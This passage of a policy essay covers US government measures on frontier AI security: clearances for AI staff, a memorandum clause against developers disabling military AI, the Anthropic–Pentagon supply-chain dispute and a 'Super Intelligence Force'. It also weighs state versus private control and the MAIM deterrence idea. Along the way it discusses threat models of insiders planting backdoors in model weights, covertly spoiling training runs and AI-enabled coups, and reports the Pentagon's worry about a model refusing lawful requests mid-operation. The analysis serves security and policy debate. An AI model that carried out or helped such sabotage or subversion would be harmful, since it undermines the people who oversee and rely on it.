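The memorandum puts these duties on agencies, not on developers. A company can decline the help, and nobody can go to court to demand it. Another Trump order encourages but does not require developers to submit powerful new models to a 30-day government review before release (Government Executive, 2026). Voluntary help is valuable to a company that wants good security but lacks information or expertise. It does nothing about leaders who neglect security, because they can stay out of the partnership.

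### Security clearances for AI staff

The memorandum doesn't define "personnel vetting". It could mean a quick check of names against government records, or a full security clearance, which is a government decision that someone may see classified information. For a clearance, an employer has to sponsor the applicant, who lists past jobs, addresses, debts and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. If officials grant the clearance, they keep checking for new problems.

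The state can vet applicants better than Halden can, because it can compare their contacts with what intelligence agencies know about foreign spies. But it still makes mistakes, as when Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen held clearances while they spied. Requiring clearances for all researchers would also exclude most foreign citizens. Halden could instead require them only for the few dozen people who can copy the weights, approve training data or change the list of approvers.

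Clearances also give officials power over critics. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, lost his clearance in 1954 after opposing a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The government annulled that decision only in 2022, 55 years after his death. If everyone at Halden needed a clearance, an official could end a whistleblower's career there without having to prove anything in public.

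### The clause that treats developers as possible saboteurs

Section 2(c) of the memorandum requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no one can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

This wording names the supplier and the enemy in the same phrase. It also covers what a company can do, whatever its intentions, so a developer that could switch off a model in wartime is a problem even if it never would. The memorandum therefore offers to protect developers from saboteurs in one section and guards against the developers themselves in another.

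The state has good reasons both to protect AI developers and to control them. A chief executive who had taken control of Halden could threaten to shut down the army's targeting model, and an engineer who worked for Varn could shut it down without warning. The clause is the closest thing in American policy to a safeguard against a developer's own leaders, though it covers only systems the government relies on.

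The memorandum lets agencies meet this requirement "through contractual clauses or other means", but a contract can't remove people's ability to break it. Some of OpenAI's cleared staff, for example, could presumably still interrupt the Pentagon's access to the company's models. The threat of a government lawsuit might deter OpenAI, but it would not deter a disloyal employee who doesn't care what happens to the company.

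To remove the ability, the military would need its own copy of the model on its own machines, and would have to test every update before accepting it. This would create another copy to steal and a new group of government insiders, and would prevent the developer from noticing forbidden uses. It wouldn't help if someone had put a backdoor in the weights before the military received them.

The clause could even slow down an honest developer. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company can no longer withdraw a deployed model from military use on its own. Suppose Halden discovers at two in the morning that the army's model has a backdoor. Halden should be able to reach an officer who can approve a shutdown within minutes, because a slow procedure would keep the sabotaged model running.

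Agencies are to enforce this by ending contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each exception within 30 days to two of the president's assistants. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, connects the clause with a dispute that had begun several months earlier.

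### Anthropic and the Pentagon

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic signs a $200 million contract with the Pentagon |
| February 2026 | Talks about how the Pentagon may use Claude have failed, and it labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 3 March | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally bars Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain, under two laws |
| March | Anthropic challenges both decisions in court |
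| 27 August | A federal judge in California rules for Anthropic on one of the laws |
| 10 September | The Pentagon says it has moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rules against Anthropic on the other law, by two votes to one |
| 30 September | The Pentagon's deadline for ending all work with Anthropic |
| By 13 November | Anthropic has challenged the appeals court's ruling |

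Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful purposes". When the talks failed, the Pentagon went beyond looking for another supplier and used powers that Congress had created to keep dangerous products out of government systems. Those powers also apply to the Pentagon's contractors.

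The two courts considered largely the same facts under different laws. The California case involved 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The judge found that Anthropic did not fit that description and that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. The court permanently blocked the designation under § 3252.

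The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions to it, extract data or otherwise manipulate it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, decided that the person need not intend harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

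The majority also thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, and so had not punished Anthropic for exercising free speech in its public statements. It agreed that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before excluding a company, but called this a harmless error.

The government's stronger evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. But the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court was satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of every company that trains and maintains a model.

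### Who had the better argument?

The Pentagon's best argument is about who should decide how the military uses AI. An aircraft manufacturer doesn't choose which targets its aircraft may bomb, and voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive if they dislike his policy on surveillance. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work. If a model refuses a request halfway through an operation, soldiers could die while someone looks for a way around it.

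Anthropic can reply that a company is free to decline a sale. It told the Pentagon about its two limits, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. A customer can plan around a restriction that the supplier has disclosed, but not around hidden sabotage. An exclusion that also applies to contractors looks more like a penalty for refusing a deal than a defence against sabotage.

The Pentagon was right to want a model that would not refuse lawful orders without warning. Nobody can list in advance everything a trained model will refuse, so this risk was real even though Anthropic was honest about its policy. But switching suppliers solved most of the problem. Vincent reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved months before September and that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". If the replacements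 are that good, the legal designation added little protection.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same power against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants. OpenAI's contract also has restrictions. The company now has to negotiate with a government that could use the law against it, although the government has shown no sign of doing so.

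Nguyen thinks the dispute raised the questions of who controls a system once the military has it and what the military may do with it. The memorandum's clause gives the government control. It forbids unlawful surveillance and leaves the rules on autonomous weapons to a later revision, but it doesn't settle who decides what counts as lawful. Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits, which seems better than leaving them to a company's terms of use or to the Pentagon's reading of its own powers.

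### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. They report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

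The force's job is to write a report, within 120 days, on the risks of AI and what the government should do about them. It does not regulate AI developers. Under its reported charter, the force is to consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a requirement would matter a great deal for insider threats. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also quotes Democrats' objections, including Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that the force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. A later president could abolish the force as easily as Trump created it.

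A reporting duty would fill a large gap, because companies have little incentive to reveal thefts or sabotage and the voluntary partnerships don't change that. But developers might hesitate to report to the force, since they would be revealing their weaknesses to their largest military customer. Michael, one of the force's leaders, buys AI for the Pentagon and has publicly defended the case against Anthropic.

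At its first meeting, the force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable. Clayton said afterwards that AI companies face both commercial and state-sponsored espionage. He gave the OpenAI case as an example of how far people will go, but did not claim that a state was behind it.

Prosecutors in that case filed an 11-page memorandum (not to be confused with NSPM-11) on 18 October, asking a judge to keep Abdulrahman Alfozan in jail before his trial. CBS News reports that they argued his conduct could endanger national security, partly because OpenAI's executives had met government officials in the room around the time he allegedly bugged it. The charge itself is about illegal recording, as his lawyer has emphasised.

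### The case for state control

It is odd to let a private company choose how well to guard AI that might decide a war, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project starts from this point. A state can require clearances, put researchers in guarded buildings, prosecute leakers and spend money on security without worrying about a competitor's next release. In a democracy, its officials also answer to elected leaders, while Halden's chief executive may answer to nobody.

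The state could control a frontier AI developer without having civil servants train the models. For example, the US Department of Energy owns the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory but pays a contractor to run it. NSPM-11 leaves some room for a similar arrangement by allowing agencies to develop AI themselves when a commercial product would be unsuitable, and by calling for a plan for high-security government computing facilities.

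The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for state involvement in AI development, but it also shows the danger from insiders. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom British security officers had cleared, and Theodore Hall, a younger colleague, had legitimate access to Los Alamos and passed designs to the Soviet Union despite the site's guards, censored mail and remote location. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied an American one.

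A single government project would have some advantages against theft, but it would make subversion more dangerous. Suppose each of five companies has a 2 percent chance per year of losing its best model to a thief, and the same chance of an insider subverting it, while a government project has a 1 percent chance of each. Suppose also that the army compares the answers of two companies' models, so it misses the subversion only if someone has tampered with both.

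| Yearly chance that | Five companies | One government project |
|---|---|---|
| A thief gets at least one leading model | 9.6% | 1% |
| The army relies on a subverted model without noticing | 0.04% | 1% |

The army would be 25 times as likely to rely on a subverted model without noticing if it used a single government project instead of several companies, even though the project is more secure than any of the companies. The advantage of having several suppliers would be smaller in practice, because attacks on different companies would not be fully independent and the army might not check carefully. A government could also keep some of this advantage by funding two separate projects.

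The project might also lose its lead under state control. Researchers who dislike military work or can't get clearances would leave, and some would go abroad. Nguyen describes the American government as a customer of a technology that it "cannot replicate". If he is right, the state could take over a developer but would struggle to keep it at the frontier.

### The case for keeping the state at a distance

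Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's warning about AI-enabled coups applies to governments as well as companies. A government that owned the best models would be much harder to resist than a chief executive with the same models, because it also controls the police and the army.

The Anthropic dispute makes this worry more concrete. One court has found that officials punished Anthropic for its public statements, although another court, considering a different legal question, saw no such punishment. The appeals court also treated Claude's training as a possible risk because it might limit what the military could do. Training models to refuse to help with a coup is one of the best proposals for preventing an AI-enabled coup, but on a broad reading of the ruling, it could make a model a supply-chain risk.

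Critics also doubt that the executive branch will restrain itself. The privacy organisation EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only lip service to civil liberties. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who studies how military innovations spread, thinks the memorandum has much in common with President Biden's policy and likes its emphasis on human accountability. But he thinks accountability works only if the people in charge respect checks on their power, and he doubts that many people trust this White House to do so.

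The administration can reply that a company is no safer a guardian than the state. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum emphasises a chain of command that runs from the American people through the president to the soldier. Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's directors have no mandate from the public. If the state kept its distance entirely, developers would have to face foreign intelligence services alone.

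Of the four approaches, state help for independent companies has the strongest case, but it needs two changes. The minimum protections should be compulsory, because voluntary ones don't reach the companies that need them most. The officials who vet a developer's staff or receive its reports of breaches should also be separate from those who buy its models. With that separation, if Halden refused to sell the army a surveillance tool, the army could buy one from another company but couldn't threaten the clearances of Halden's engineers.

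### Could good protection weaken deterrence?

All four approaches assume that a country is safer when its developers are hard to sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give a reason to doubt this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state seems about to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project. Each state expects this, so none tries to build such AI.

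The rivals can escalate in steps, starting by spying on the project, then using insiders to tamper with its weights or training data, or hackers to quietly spoil its training runs. If this fails, they can openly launch cyberattacks on its power supplies or cooling systems. As a last resort, they can bomb the data centres. Insider sabotage, which a developer sees as a threat, is therefore one of the less violent ways to keep the balance of power.

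Protecting AI developers against sabotage could encourage a government to bid for dominance. Suppose the government values a successful bid at 10 and expects to lose 5 if a rival sabotages it. If the chance of sabotage is 80 percent, the expected value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so the government stays out. If better security cuts that chance to 50 percent, the expected value becomes 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the bid looks worthwhile. A rival that saw the security improving might also attack before it lost the chance.

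There are several serious objections to MAIM:

- **Rivals may not know when to act.** A missile silo is visible from space, but a better training method is not. A state could sabotage a harmless project or overlook the dangerous one.
- **Sabotage may not last.** A developer with good snapshots can repeat a spoiled training run, and it can keep copies of the weights far from any data centre that a rival might bomb.
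- **The threat may not be credible.** Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

Supporters can reply that deterrence does not require certainty. A government may hold back if it thinks sabotage is likely, even if its rivals sometimes misjudge. States can also reduce the risk of mistakes by telling each other which projects they would consider intolerable. The threat could be credible because a state that expects a rival to dominate it permanently might accept a high risk of war, and the escalation ladder gives it many options short of bombing.

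These replies are reasonable, but they don't fully answer the point about lasting damage. Sabotage that delays a developer by a few weeks would have to be repeated, and the developer would learn from each attempt how to prevent the next. MAIM is more plausible as an explanation of why a race would be dangerous than as a stable way to avoid one.

It is also a weak argument against most protection from insiders. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want developers to guard their weights so that terrorists can't steal them. A secret loyalty doesn't deter anyone while it stays secret, so a country loses no stability by preventing one. If Halden leaves itself open to a foreign government that wants to preserve a balance of power, it is also open to an engineer with a grudge.

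The conflict is strongest over covert sabotage of training. If Halden's safeguards stopped every recruit Varn placed inside, Varn would lose one of its quieter options. It could still attack the power supply or the building, so a crisis might turn violent sooner. Halden's government could reduce that danger by letting Varn's experts inspect its largest data centres to verify how they are using their chips, without letting the experts near the weights. The inspectors might be spies too, so Halden would have to watch them at least as closely as its own staff.
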